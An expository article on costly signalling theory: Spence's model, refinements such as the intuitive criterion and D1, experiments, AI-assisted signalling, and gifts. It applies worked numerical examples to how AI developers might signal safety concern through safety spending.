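# Costly signalling of safety effort when private concern cannot be observed

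## How costly actions reveal hidden types: the basic model, 1973 to 1987

Costly signalling is conveying a hidden fact through an observable action that uses up resources. Economists and biologists began to model it in the 1970s, thinking respectively of workers who acquire degrees and deer that grow extra-large antlers. Spending on safety can work in the same way. Outsiders see a company spend money and staff time to make its products less likely to hurt people, and they form a view of how much the company cares.

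Suppose two AI developers each spend a tenth of their budget on testing systems before release. The managers of one want to prevent harm and would spend the money even if nobody knew about it. The managers of the other mainly want regulators, customers and prospective staff to think they care about preventing harm. An outsider sees the same share of the budget going to testing at both developers, but the motive still matters, because a developer that spends for its reputation has no reason to continue once that reputation is no longer useful to it.

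An actor's concern is the value it places on preventing harm to others for its own sake. Perceived concern is the observer's estimate of that value, and the reputational stake is what the actor gains from each extra unit of perceived concern. In the basic model, observers know the reputational stake, the cost of safety and the possible levels of concern, but not the level a particular developer has. This strong assumption, which later work relaxes, isolates the question of whether spending can reveal concern at all.

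### Senders, receivers and beliefs

Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007) reduces such situations to two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender knows something that the receiver does not, which game theorists call the sender's type. The sender chooses a signal, which can be any observable action. The receiver sees the signal, forms a belief about the type and responds. When the signal is safety effort, the sender is the developer, the type is its concern for safety, and the receiver is whoever rewards the developer for seeming concerned.

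The usual solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which consists of strategies for both players and the receiver's beliefs. Each type of sender chooses the signal that serves it best, given how the receiver will respond. After every signal, even an unexpected one, the receiver chooses the best response given its beliefs. Those beliefs follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. It does not apply after a signal that no type sends, because that signal has probability zero, so the definition allows any beliefs there.

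In a separating equilibrium, different types send different signals, so the receiver can infer the type from the signal. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing about their type. In mixed cases, some types share a signal and others send their own.

Most of this theory grew from an example in Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer cannot tell in advance how productive an applicant will be. Workers in Group I produce 1 and workers in Group II produce 2. A level y of education costs a Group I worker y and a Group II worker y/2, and it does not affect productivity. If the employer believes that anyone with at least y* of education produces 2 and anyone with less produces 1, and pays wages to match, applicants have no reason to choose any level except 0 or y*. Group I chooses 0 if 1 > 2 − y*, which requires y* above 1. Group II chooses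 y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which requires y* below 2. For any threshold between 1 and 2, hiring therefore always confirms the employer's belief, so the employer has no reason to change it.

Education that teaches nothing can still sort workers perfectly, but here it leaves everyone worse off, even though each worker is acting sensibly. If the groups are equally large, an employer who could not observe education would pay everybody 1.5. With signalling, Group I gets 1 and Group II gets 2 − y*/2, which is also below 1.5. Raising the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 makes Group II even worse off without improving the sorting.

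Spence also found equilibria in which education reveals nothing about a worker's productivity. The employer might treat anyone below y* as a Group I worker and anyone at or above it as an average applicant. If the groups are equal in size and y* is below 0.5, everyone acquires y* of education to avoid the low wage. The requirement can last indefinitely even though it doesn't distinguish between the groups. Safety practices that every firm in an industry adopts could likewise be uninformative, even if they are costly.

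Separation is possible in Spence's example because education costs productive workers less. If it cost both groups the same, any wage schedule that tempted one group would tempt the other. The general form of this requirement is the single-crossing condition. Sobel states it for two packages, a small signal with a poor response and a large signal with a better one. If a type finds the large package at least as good as the small one, every higher type strictly prefers the large one. Applied to safety, this means that more concerned types will always make a greater safety effort for the same gain in perceived concern. The name comes from a graph in which each type's curves join the combinations of signal and response it finds equally good. The curves of any two types cross at most once.

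Kreps and Sobel (1994) explain in *Signalling* that single crossing implies a higher type never sends a lower signal than a lower type does. They also warn that single crossing is an assumption about the situation and can fail. For instance, it is not natural in models of litigation.

Sobel shows that a message carries no information in equilibrium when it costs nothing to send and every type wants the same response from the receiver. All developers would like to seem concerned about safety. If observers believed a free statement such as "we care", every developer would make it, and observers would have to stop believing it.

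### The safety-spending example

A small invented model makes the logic concrete. Its units correspond to no real budget, and its only merit is that one can solve it by hand. A developer with concern θ chooses safety effort a, and observers then estimate its concern at θ̂. The developer's payoff is

θa − a²/2 + kθ̂.

The term θa is the value to the developer of preventing harm through its effort. The term a²/2 is the cost of that effort, which rises faster the more the developer already does. The last term, kθ̂, is reputation, where k is the reputational stake. This single number represents the observer's whole response (custom, trust and lighter regulation).

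If observers already knew θ, effort could not change kθ̂, and the developer would weigh only the first two terms. These are largest at a = θ, so a developer with concern 2 would choose a = 2. The two terms add up to θ²/2 − (a − θ)²/2, so any departure from a = θ lowers their sum by half the square of the departure. Every figure below comes from that rule.

The example satisfies single crossing. When effort rises from 2 to 3, a developer with θ = 2 goes from its preferred level to 1 above it, and its cost rises from 0 to 0.5. A developer with θ = 1 goes from 1 above its preferred level to 2 above it, and its cost rises by 1.5, from 0.5 to 2. At k = 1, perceived concern would have to rise by 1.5 to compensate the less concerned developer, but only by 0.5 to compensate the more concerned one.

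In Spence's model, workers gain nothing from education except the wage, so they would acquire none if employers couldn't observe it. A concerned developer, by contrast, would spend on safety even if nobody were watching. Sobel notes that senders who value some of the signal for its own sake still spend more than they would under full information.

### Two levels of concern

In a separating equilibrium with k = 1 and concern equal to either 1 or 2, observers can identify the less concerned developer, so it gains nothing by making more effort than it wants to. It chooses a = 1 and receives 1.5.

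The more concerned developer would like to spend 2. But if an effort of 2 were enough to pass for a concern of 2, the less concerned developer would make that effort as well: moving from 1 to 2 would cost it 0.5 and bring it one extra unit of perceived concern, worth 1. Imitation stops paying only when

(a − 1)²/2 ≥ 1, that is, when a ≥ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41.

So the more concerned developer has to choose an effort of 2.41. The extra 0.41 is exaggeration, meaning effort above what the same actor would choose if observers already knew its concern. Exaggeration lowers its payoff by 0.41²/2, or 0.086, leaving it with 3.914 instead of the 4 it would receive if its concern were known. It still does better than if it chose 2 and observers took it for the less concerned type, which would give it 3.

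The more concerned developer exaggerates its effort only if the reputational stake, k, is large enough. The less concerned developer gains k by passing for the other type, so deterring it takes an effort of at least 1 + √(2k). This exceeds 2, the effort the more concerned developer would choose anyway, only if k exceeds 1/2. At k = 0.3, for example, imitation would give the less concerned developer a reputational gain of 0.3, but the extra effort would lower its payoff by 0.5. It therefore does not imitate, the more concerned developer chooses exactly 2, and observers can tell the two apart without either distorting its effort. More generally, if the two levels of concern differ by Δ, exaggeration begins when k exceeds Δ/2.

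An observer who knows that the reputational stake k is 1 and that concern is either 1 or 2 can infer a developer's concern from an effort of 2.41. An observer who is unsure about k cannot, because a developer with concern 2.41 and no reputational stake would spend the same amount.

Like Spence's model, this one has a range of possible thresholds. If observers credit a developer with concern 2 only when it spends 3, the more concerned developer will spend 3, since doing so lowers its payoff by 0.5 and failing to do so lowers it by 1. Any required effort between 2.41 and 3.41 supports a separating equilibrium. The one at 2.41, called the least-cost separating equilibrium, has the smallest exaggeration that still deters imitation and is the best separating equilibrium for every type of sender.

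Economists often associate this outcome with Riley's *Informational Equilibrium* (1979). Riley found that a market where buyers know less about quality than sellers do has no Nash equilibrium if there is a continuum of quality levels. Kreps and Sobel explain that when uninformed buyers propose the terms, a newcomer can often profit by offering a single contract that attracts several types. To address this, Riley let rival buyers react with further offers. A newcomer who foresees those reactions expects to lose money and stays out, so the least-cost separating outcome remains stable. When the informed side moves first, the usual argument for the same outcome restricts what observers may believe after an unexpected action. These restrictions date from the late 1980s.

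The two types can be told apart only if a signal of the right size is available. Spence pointed out that if education came only in amounts of 1 and 3, his productive workers could not distinguish themselves, because one unit would be too easy to copy and three would cost more than they were worth. The same is true in the safety-spending example. If a developer could choose only efforts of 1, 2 or 4, the more concerned type could not show its concern, because the less concerned type would copy an effort of 2, and an effort of 4 would cost the more concerned type 2 units to gain 1.

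The other feature is that the calculation does not depend on how common the less concerned developers are. If ninety-nine developers in a hundred had a concern of 2, each would still have to spend 2.41 to avoid being mistaken for the one less concerned developer. If all hundred had a concern of 2, and observers knew it, each would spend 2. Kreps and Sobel make the same observation about used cars, where even a very small share of bad cars forces the owners of all the good ones to offer long warranties. They call this perhaps the least appealing aspect of the theory.

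### A continuum of types

Real concern presumably comes in more than two grades, and intermediate grades make exaggeration worse. Sobel's method for finding the least-cost equilibrium starts with the lowest type, which does as it likes. Each higher type then chooses its best effort among those that the type just below would not copy. With k = 1 and a third type, θ = 1.5, between the other two, the lowest type spends 1. The middle type has to spend 2, because the lowest would accept a loss of up to 0.5 to gain half a unit of perceived concern. The highest type then has to spend 2.62 to deter a middle type that is already spending 2. With the same concern and stake, it spent 2.41 when there was no middle type.

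With a continuum of types the steps merge into a curve a(θ). Consider a developer thinking about a little more effort. Each extra unit costs it a − θ, the amount by which it already exceeds its preferred level. In return observers raise their estimate of its concern by 1/a′(θ), since a′(θ) is the extra effort that goes with one more unit of concern, and the developer values that at k/a′(θ). At the best choice gain and cost are equal, which gives

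a′(θ) = k/(a − θ).

This derivation assumes that the curve is smooth, which the definition of equilibrium does not guarantee. *Incentive Compatibility in Signaling Games with a Continuum of Types* (Mailath, 1987) showed that if no type wants to copy another, either of two further conditions makes the strategy differentiable. One condition fixes what the type at the end of the range does, and the other is a monotonicity requirement close to single crossing. *Incentive Compatibility and Differentiability* (Mailath and von Thadden, 2010) restates the theorem with all its assumptions, and the safety-spending example meets them. Each type has a single best effort when observers know its concern, every type gains from seeming more concerned, and the marginal value of effort rises with concern.

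Many curves satisfy the equation, and the lowest type's effort provides the starting point that selects one. In a separating equilibrium, observers identify this type as the lowest, so they cannot think worse of it whatever else it does. If it were exaggerating by exerting more than its preferred effort, it could drop to that level and save the extra cost without harming its reputation. It therefore chooses its preferred effort, so a(θ_low) = θ_low.

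Write x for exaggeration, a − θ. The equation becomes x′(θ) = (k − x)/x, so exaggeration keeps growing as long as it is below k, and ever more slowly as it approaches k. The solution is

θ − θ_low = −x − k ln(1 − x/k).

The table gives values for k = 1 and a lowest concern of 1. The loss is how much less a developer receives than it would if observers knew its concern.

| Concern θ | Effort a | Exaggeration x | Loss x²/2 |
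|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.19 | 1.69 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 2.00 | 2.84 | 0.84 | 0.354 |
| 2.40 | 3.30 | 0.90 | 0.405 |

A developer whose concern is 0.19 above the lowest type's exaggerates by half the largest possible amount, and one 1.40 above exaggerates by nine tenths of it. Exaggeration rises fastest near the lowest type. A developer only 0.01 more concerned than that type exaggerates by about 0.135, because a little effort beyond a developer's preferred level barely lowers its payoff, which makes a small exaggeration easy to copy. Unlike the two-type case, this one has no threshold. However small k is, every developer above the lowest type exaggerates at least slightly, because a type just below would otherwise imitate it.

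The developer with concern 2 now spends 2.84 and loses 0.354, about four times its loss in the two-type case. Most of that increase comes from having to distinguish itself from developers who care almost as much as it does. Outsiders would probably have little use for such fine distinctions.

### Why nobody is deceived

It would be natural to take exaggeration for a kind of deceit. In this equilibrium it deceives no one. Observers know the curve and read it backwards: on seeing effort a they conclude that the developer's concern is

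θ̂ = a − k(1 − e^(−(a − θ_low)/k)).

Observers subtract the exaggeration they expect from the effort they see. Each type exaggerates by exactly that amount, so observers always infer its concern correctly. For example, if k = 1 and the lowest concern is 1, they infer a concern of 2 from an effort of 2.84.

The developer keeps exaggerating because observers would discount its effort even if it stopped. Suppose a developer with concern 2 stops exaggerating and spends 2. Observers expect that effort from a developer with concern 1.37, so they infer that its concern is 1.37. The developer loses more in reputation (0.63) than it saves in cost (0.354).

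Observers could not end the waste by taking effort at face value. If they set θ̂ = a, each unit of effort would bring a reputational benefit of k, and every developer would choose effort θ + k. Observers would soon notice that they were overestimating everyone's concern by k and begin to subtract it. For developers far above the bottom of the range, the equilibrium is close to this: they exaggerate by slightly less than k, and observers subtract the same amount. Near the bottom, observers cannot subtract the full k, because that would imply a concern lower than any that exists, and exaggeration falls to zero as concern approaches the minimum.

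How much developers lose by signalling depends on the stake. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) measures waste as the cost of signalling divided by what the sender would gain from proving its type for free instead of being taken for the lowest type. In the standard textbook case, where the benefit equals the perceived type and effort a costs a/θ, this share is one half for every type. The share stays the same when the stakes rise, provided that the cost is the product of one factor that depends on the action and another that depends on the type.

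The safety-spending example lacks that structure, since each type has its own preferred effort, and the stakes matter a great deal. For a developer one unit above the lowest concern, the share of the gain from being recognised that goes into the extra effort is 5 per cent at k = 0.1, 35 per cent at k = 1 and 73 per cent at k = 10. When reputation is worth little, spending tracks concern closely and at low cost. Spending still identifies concern correctly when reputation is worth a lot, but the extra effort uses up most of the gain. These figures count only the developer's losses. Frankel and Kartik leave out any benefit to others from the signalling activity, which may be considerable for extra safety effort.

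## Which equilibria survive: restrictions on beliefs, 1987 to 1996, and their critics

In the safety-spending example, the effort of 2.41 comes from the least-cost separating equilibrium, but the example has many other equilibria. Suppose that k = 1, that concern is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and that both types of developer spend 1.5. Observers cannot tell the types apart from this effort, so they estimate concern at its average, which is also 1.5. Suppose too that observers would take any other effort as proof of a concern of 1. The less concerned developer receives 1.875 and could get at most 1.5 by choosing another effort. The more concerned developer receives 3.375 and could get at most 3, so neither has a reason to change its effort. Similar beliefs support a pooling equilibrium at any effort from 1 to 2, and there are also the separating equilibria with required efforts from 2.41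 to 3.41.

Each of these equilibria depends on what observers would infer from effort levels that no developer chooses, and Bayes' rule leaves those inferences open. Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, attribute the large number of equilibria to this freedom. For example, an equilibrium may rest on the belief that a developer who spends 2.5 cares less than one who spends 1.5. Since no developer spends 2.5, observers never see evidence against the belief. A refinement is a rule that discards equilibria resting on unreasonable beliefs about unexpected actions.

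### The intuitive criterion

The best-known refinement is Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion. *The Intuitive and Divinity Criterion* (Munoz-Garcia and Espinola-Arredondo, 2011) presents it as a two-step test of an equilibrium, using an action that no type takes in that equilibrium. The first step identifies the types that could gain from the action if observers responded as favourably as any belief would justify. The other types have no reason to take it, so observers should rule them out. In the second step, observers believe only that the sender is one of the remaining types, and they respond as unfavourably as that allows. If some type would still gain, the equilibrium fails.

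Applied to the pool at 1.5, the best response a developer can hope for is an estimate of 2. Even with that estimate, the less concerned developer gains from a higher effort a only if

2.5 − (a − 1)²/2 > 1.875, that is, if a < 2.12.

The more concerned developer could gain from any effort up to 3.12. Observers who see an effort of 2.2 should therefore conclude that the developer's concern is 2. If they do, the more concerned developer can choose that effort and receive 3.98 instead of 3.375, so the pooling equilibrium does not survive.

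In *Lecture 3* of an MIT course on game theory, Wolitzky (2024) describes the reasoning as an implicit speech. By spending 2.2, the developer in effect tells observers to believe it is concerned, because a less concerned developer would have had no reason to spend so much.

The same argument works against every pool in the two-type example. An extra unit of effort is worth one unit more to a developer with concern 2 than to one with concern 1. So at the effort where the less concerned developer is indifferent about leaving the pool, the more concerned one gains from leaving by an amount equal to its increase in effort. For the pool at 1.5, that gain is 0.62.

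The criterion also rules out wasteful separating equilibria. Suppose observers believe a developer has concern 2 only if its effort is at least 3. The less concerned developer would lose by choosing 2.5 even if observers then believed it had concern 2, because its payoff would be 1.375 instead of 1.5. Observers should therefore infer concern 2 from an effort of 2.5, so the more concerned developer has no reason to choose 3. The same reasoning rules out every separating equilibrium that requires an effort above 2.41.

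The refinement rules out effort above the least-cost level, but it also rules out pools with less exaggeration, including the pool at 1, where nobody exaggerates. It does not select the equilibrium with the most safety effort. Average effort is 1.71 in the surviving equilibrium, but it would be 2 in a pool at 2 or in a separating equilibrium with a required effort of 3.

### Three levels of concern

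With more than two types, the intuitive criterion rules out too few equilibria. Suppose that a quarter of developers have a concern of 1, half have 2 and a quarter have 3. The least-cost separating efforts are 1, 2.41 and 3.47, where 3.47 is just enough to deter the middle type from imitating the highest. In another equilibrium, the lower two types both exert an effort of 2, observers estimate their concern at 1.67, and the highest type exerts 3.63 to distinguish itself from them.

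A developer with concern 2 would like to leave this pool and be recognised. Observers can rule out a concern of 1 only at an effort above 2.91, because the lowest type might choose any lower effort if it led them to estimate 3. Even after ruling out the lowest type, observers might estimate 2, so the middle type can count on no more than that. Raising its effort to 2.91 would reduce its payoff by 0.42, while the gain in perceived concern would add only 0.33. It therefore stays in the pool, and the equilibrium passes the test. Wolitzky gives this mismatch, between the estimate of 3 used to rule out the lowest type and the estimate of 2 that the middle type can count on, as the reason the argument for two types does not extend to three.

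Banks and Sobel (1987) proposed a stricter comparison. Instead of asking which types could possibly gain from an unexpected action, observers ask which type would be more willing to take it. For each type t, let D(t) be the set of responses that would make t strictly prefer the action to its equilibrium payoff, and D⁰(t) the set that would leave it indifferent. The rule that Cho and Kreps named D1 tells observers to give type t zero probability if there is another type t′ for which

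D(t) ∪ D⁰(t) ⊂ D(t′).

In words, any response that would leave t at least as well off deviating would make t′ strictly prefer to deviate. Banks and Sobel's divinity is milder, requiring only that observers give the less willing type no more weight than it had at the outset.

D1 is easy to apply to the safety-spending example because the observers' response is a single number, their estimate of the developer's concern. Under D1, observers attribute a deviation to the type that would be willing to make it for the lowest estimate. In the equilibrium with three types, a developer with concern 1 would need an estimate of at least 1.77 to choose an effort of 2.1, and one with concern 2 would need only 1.67. One with concern 3 would need 3.20, which is higher than any estimate observers could hold. Observers therefore attribute the effort to a concern of 2. The middle type can then move from 2 to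 2.1 and receive 3.995 instead of 3.67, so the pooling equilibrium fails D1. In the two-type pool at 1.5, D1 likewise attributes an effort just above 1.5 to the more concerned developer, while the intuitive criterion does so only from 2.12.

### When a single equilibrium remains

Cho and Sobel (1990), in *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games*, set out conditions under which D1 leaves a single outcome. Every type must want a more favourable response, and the receiver must respond more favourably to higher types. Single crossing must hold, and both signal and response must be able to vary continuously. A further technical condition ensures that each type has one best signal. Single crossing makes the highest type in any pool the most willing to signal slightly more, so D1 attributes a slightly higher signal to that type or a higher one. A tiny increase in effort then causes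 a jump in perceived concern, so the pool cannot last. If sufficiently costly signals exist, only the least-cost separating equilibrium survives.

Cho and Sobel also compared D1 with more demanding rules. One is universal divinity, which rules out a type whenever each response that tempts it would strictly tempt some other type, even if that other type varies with the response. These rules sometimes discard more than D1, but Cho and Sobel proved that they are all equivalent when every type ranks the receiver's responses the same way. In almost all finite games of this kind, they are also equivalent to strategic stability, Kohlberg and Mertens's requirement that an outcome survive small mistakes by the players. Cho and Sobel still preferred to argue from D1, because they found restrictions on beliefs easier to understand.

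Ramey's *D1 signaling equilibria with multiple signals and a continuum of types* (1996) extended the existence and uniqueness results to types that vary continuously. This result is the usual justification for the smooth effort curve for a continuum of concern levels. For example, Genicot's *Two-sided Altruism and Signaling* (2015) cites it to justify studying only the separating equilibrium between donors and recipients who care about each other.

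The uniqueness argument works only if developers can spend more than the pooled amount, which a ceiling on effort can prevent. Return to two equally likely types and suppose that no developer can spend more than 1.8. Both spend 1.8 in the only equilibrium that survives D1. The more concerned developer would spend more to set itself apart, but cannot. If either type spent slightly less, observers would attribute the reduction to the less concerned developer, which is more willing to cut back. With a ceiling of 2.2, the more concerned developer spends 2.2, while the less concerned one spends 2.2 with a probability of about 39 per cent and 1 otherwise. The types separate fully only if the ceiling is at least 2.41. Cho and Sobel mention a government that signals through low inflation but cannot push it below a certain floor, so different types of government may pool at that floor. Pooling at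 a social norm can also survive if the most concerned developers are the most averse to exceeding the norm.

D1 can also leave several equilibria standing when the signal is all-or-nothing. In an example from Cho and Sobel, the sender can choose only 0 or 1, and a pooling equilibrium, a partly separating one and a fully separating one all survive D1. Many safety measures are closer to this than to a continuous budget. For example, a developer either submits to an outside audit or does not.

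### An equilibrium that nobody would choose

The main objection to these refinements concerns populations in which almost every developer is the more concerned type. If q is the probability that a developer's concern is 2, observers estimate concern at 1 + q when both types pool at an effort of 2. The less concerned developer then receives 1 + q, which is more than its separating payoff of 1.5 if q exceeds 0.5. The more concerned developer receives 3 + q, which is more than its separating payoff of 3.914 if q exceeds 0.914.

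| Equilibrium | Less concerned developer | More concerned developer |
|---|---|---|
| Separation, efforts 1 and 2.41 | 1.50 | 3.914 |
| Pool at 2, q = 0.5 | 1.50 | 3.50 |
| Pool at 2, q = 0.95 | 1.95 | 3.95 |

At q = 0.95 both types prefer pooling to separating, but the intuitive criterion still rules out the pool. The less concerned developer would not spend more than 2.05, even if observers then estimated its concern at 2. The more concerned developer can therefore spend just over 2.05, persuade observers that its concern is 2, and gain 0.05. Once observers accept this reasoning, it leads to the separating equilibrium, where the more concerned developer spends 2.41 and is worse off than in the pool.

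Joseph Stiglitz put the objection to Cho and Kreps, who reported it in their paper, and Zeng (2025) sets it out in detail in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*. The implicit speech is inconsistent because it changes what observers should believe about an effort of 2.05 but not what they believe about an effort of 2. If every more concerned developer moved to 2.05, observers should conclude that any developer still at 2 has a concern of 1. A less concerned developer that stayed would then receive only 1, so it would also move to 2.05, where passing for the more concerned type would yield roughly 1.95. But if both types choose 2.05, observers should estimate concern at 1.95, as they did in the original pool, so the more concerned developer would gain nothing from its extra effort.

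Zeng points out that Cho and Kreps admitted their criterion was "not completely intuitive". D1 has the same weakness because it also restricts beliefs about unexpected actions while holding beliefs about expected ones fixed.

Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1993), in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games*, replied with a refinement that compares whole equilibria. Suppose no type takes a certain action in the current equilibrium, but some types take it in a rival one. If all of those types do at least as well in the rival equilibrium as in the current one, and at least one does better, observers should interpret the action as they would in the rival equilibrium. If their current beliefs conflict with that interpretation, the rival defeats the current equilibrium. An equilibrium is undefeated if no other equilibrium defeats it.

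At q = 0.95 the pool at 2 defeats separation. No type spends 2 in the separating equilibrium, and both types would be better off if they both did. Observers who see an effort of 2 should therefore estimate concern at 1.95 rather than 1, and the more concerned developer then prefers 2 to 2.41. Separation does not defeat the pool, since neither type gains from it. When q is below 0.914, the more concerned developer does better by separating than in any pool, so separation is the undefeated outcome. Unlike the outcome selected by the intuitive criterion, the undefeated outcome depends on how common concern is.

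The drawback is that several equilibria may remain. At q = 0.95, among equilibria in which no type randomises, pools at any effort from about 1.73 to 2 are undefeated, because the less concerned developer prefers the lower-effort pools and the more concerned developer prefers the higher-effort ones. In a working paper, Zeng notes that this multiplicity is typical and proposes selecting the equilibrium that gives the highest type the highest payoff.

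An example with three types of worker shows why. The medium type gets 2.10 if all three types pool and 1.85 if it pools only with the high type, so it prefers the larger pool. But the high type gets 2.13 in the smaller pool and leaves. Anyone who stays is then taken to be medium or low and gets 1.36, so the medium type leaves too. Zeng's theorem assumes that the lowest signal is the cheapest for everybody, which is not true when developers value safety effort for its own sake. If the rule were applied to the safety-spending example anyway, it would pick separation below 0.914 and the pool at 2 above 0.914.

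Cai, Riley and Ye (2006), in *Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test*, also sought to avoid selecting separation where it makes no sense, by letting groups of neighbouring types deviate together. All these alternatives imply that identical safety effort across an industry is harder to interpret than D1 would suggest. If observers are already almost sure that developers are concerned, a common level of effort may persist because no developer has enough to gain from standing out. Where doubt is widespread, a concerned developer has much to gain, so it would be more telling if none tried.

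### Beliefs from experience

*Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2017) defends restrictions on beliefs without imaginary speeches. In its model, large populations of senders and receivers learn from repeated play. Senders are long-lived and patient, so young ones, who don't yet know how receivers respond, experiment with unusual signals. Some types have more to gain from a given experiment than others, so receivers learn from experience which types tend to send which signal, and this restricts their beliefs.

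Clark and Fudenberg (2021), in *Justified Communication Equilibrium*, use such a learning model to derive a rule stricter than the intuitive criterion. According to Wolitzky, it gives the same answer as D1 when all types value the receiver's responses equally. The safety-spending example meets this condition because each unit of perceived concern is worth k to every type. D1 can thus have a justification to which the Stiglitz critique does not apply, even when everyone prefers the pool. But this justification requires many senders with long histories of trial and error, and a handful of AI developers facing a new regulator provide much less experience to learn from.

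Wolitzky also describes work by Denti in which receivers have to pay to observe the signal. Nobody would pay to detect an action that never occurs, so a threat to punish such an action doesn't deter anyone. If all types pool on one action, observers learn nothing from it and stop looking, and the types that disliked the action then abandon it. In the case Wolitzky works through, the receiver keeps watching only if the weaker type occasionally deviates. The frequency of these deviations falls to zero as the cost of observation does. On this view, a safety practice that looks the same everywhere would need occasional lapses to make inspection worthwhile.

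### Tests in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people reason as the refinements assume. The standard test case comes from Cho and Kreps. A person who is either strong or weak chooses beer or quiche for breakfast, and an observer then decides whether to challenge them to a duel. Strong people prefer beer, weak people prefer quiche, and both would rather avoid a duel. When most people are strong, there is an equilibrium in which everyone has beer and another in which everyone has quiche, with no duel in either. The quiche equilibrium fails the intuitive criterion. Weak people already get their preferred breakfast without a duel and could not gain by switching to beer, so the observer should infer that a beer drinker is strong.

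Brandts and Holt tested this kind of reasoning in 1992 and followed up in 1993. *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games* used two kinds of game. In the first, only one of the two Nash equilibria required the receiver to respond sensibly to unexpected signals. In the second, both equilibria met this requirement, but only one passed the test behind the intuitive criterion. Brandts and Holt found that changing the payoffs, while keeping the same equilibria, altered how play developed over the rounds. Under some payoffs, the less refined equilibrium appeared more often.

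Brandts and Holt's explanation was that subjects form beliefs from what they see and adjust step by step, so play may settle on an equilibrium that a logical refinement would discard. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* fitted a more general learning model to such games and found that the Brandts–Holt process captures the direction in which subjects switch strategies but not the rate.

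Banks, Camerer and Porter (1994), in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, tested increasingly strong refinements, from plain Nash equilibrium to strategic stability. Each game had one equilibrium that satisfied a given refinement and another that did not. Subjects tended to reach the more refined equilibrium for refinements up to divinity, but not consistently for stronger ones, and Banks and colleagues concluded that outcomes depend on the game. Receivers' actions tended to match the Nash equilibrium, but senders followed no single decision rule. This is a difficulty for refinements that rely on receivers to work out why a sender did something unexpected.

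*Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* (Cadsby, Frank and Maksimovic, 1998) reports the experiment closest to the Stiglitz critique. Firms knew more about their own value than investors did and could buy a signal that was pure waste. The reasoning behind the intuitive criterion often predicted badly when an equilibrium that was better for everyone was also available. The outcome seemed to depend on how much a more valuable firm could gain by leaving the pool and successfully signalling its type. In the safety-spending example, that gain is up to 0.62 in the pool at 1.5 with equal odds, and 0.05 in the pool at 2 with q = 0.95. If developers behaved like these subjects, the first pool would probably break up and the second might well last. The subjects were students playing simple games for modest sums, so the results are better evidence about how people reason than about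 what firms will do.

### When AI makes signals cheaper to imitate

D1 can rule out pooling equilibria only if a higher type is more willing than a lower type to signal slightly more. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, examines what happens when AI tools disrupt that ranking. Applicants of high or low ability submit written work, and employers cannot see whether they used AI. Every applicant can buy assistance for a membership fee plus a charge per unit of use. The assistance saves low-ability applicants more effort, so they start using it at a lower quality of work than high-ability applicants do. Over some range of quality, improving the work is therefore less burdensome for a low-ability applicant using AI than for a high-ability applicant who still writes unaided.

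An invented example that fits Vaccari's assumptions shows the effect. Suppose that without AI, each unit of quality costs a low-ability applicant 1 and a high-ability applicant 0.8. With AI, it costs them 0.4 and 0.3, plus a membership fee of 0.6. The fee becomes worth paying at a quality of 1 for the low-ability applicant and 1.2 for the high-ability applicant. If both submit work of quality 1, improving it slightly costs the low-ability applicant 0.4 per unit and the high-ability applicant 0.8, so D1 no longer attributes a slight improvement to high ability. The high-ability applicant is more willing to improve only above a quality of 2, and reaching that level costs either applicant an extra 0.4. If recognition as high-ability is worth less than that, and low-ability applicants find the pool worth joining, the pool survives D1. Without AI, D1 would attribute any small improvement to high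 ability, and the pool would not survive.

In Vaccari's model, applicants can also provide evidence that AI cannot easily produce, such as a supervised work trial, where high-ability applicants keep a strong cost advantage. Pooling then survives only through the ceiling effect, when everyone already uses all the available trial time and nobody can reveal higher ability by doing a slightly longer trial. Making more trial time available can end complete pooling, although some low-ability applicants may still copy high-ability ones.

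Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, reach a different result by assuming that all workers can use AI equally well. Workers buy AI output and submit it as their own. As long as they cannot also sell output, an equilibrium that fully separates them always exists. But purchases by less able workers raise the standard that abler ones must meet. Unless AI is very cheap, the most able buy none and work harder than before. When the submitted work has no value beyond what it signals, as with a student's exercises, no worker gains from access to AI in this equilibrium. Imitation makes it harder to stand out in both models, but whether standing out remains possible or worthwhile differs between them because they make different assumptions about whom AI helps most.

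Both papers model differences in ability rather than concern. Able applicants stand out because good work is easier for them. In the safety-spending example, every developer faces the same cost, and a concerned one is willing to do more only because its effort prevents harm. If a developer used AI to write a longer safety report without making its product any safer, the report would cost every developer the same and prevent no harm. Concerned developers would have no more reason than others to write it, so its length could not reveal concern, whatever it cost.

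## Gifts between altruists: why privately known altruism makes gifts larger, 1988 to 2015

In the safety-spending example, a developer gains k from each unit of perceived concern, but the example doesn't explain why. Research on gifts offers one explanation. If two people care about each other, each has a reason to seem caring, even if neither wants esteem for its own sake. Their gifts may then be larger than if each could see how much the other cared.

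### Presents and wills as signals

Gifts puzzled economists because most recipients would get more from the money than from an object somebody else chose. Camerer (1988), in *Gifts as Economic Signals and Social Symbols*, treated a gift as a signal of how much the giver intends to invest in a relationship, and showed that an inefficient gift can be the better signal. In *Conspicuous Generosity*, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2010) summarise his argument that gifts of little use to the recipient keep out people who would enter relationships just to collect them.

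Prendergast and Stole (2001), in *The non-monetary nature of gifts*, looked at what a present reveals about how well the giver knows the recipient's tastes. The giver could hand over cash and say what he would have bought, but in many circumstances he buys the object anyway. Anyone can name a present without risk, but buying one is a gamble for a giver who doesn't know what the recipient likes.

Wills can also reveal affection. More than two-thirds of Americans who die leaving several children divide their estates exactly equally, although gifts made during a parent's lifetime are usually unequal. *Bequests as Signals* (Bernheim and Severinov, 2003) explains this by assuming that children learn about a parent's altruism from how the estate is divided. A parent with a mild favourite may then prefer an equal split to a small difference that the children would read as a ranking. Parents with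 different feelings therefore write the same will, which signalling theory calls pooling. The theory also accounts for unigeniture, the custom of leaving everything to one child.

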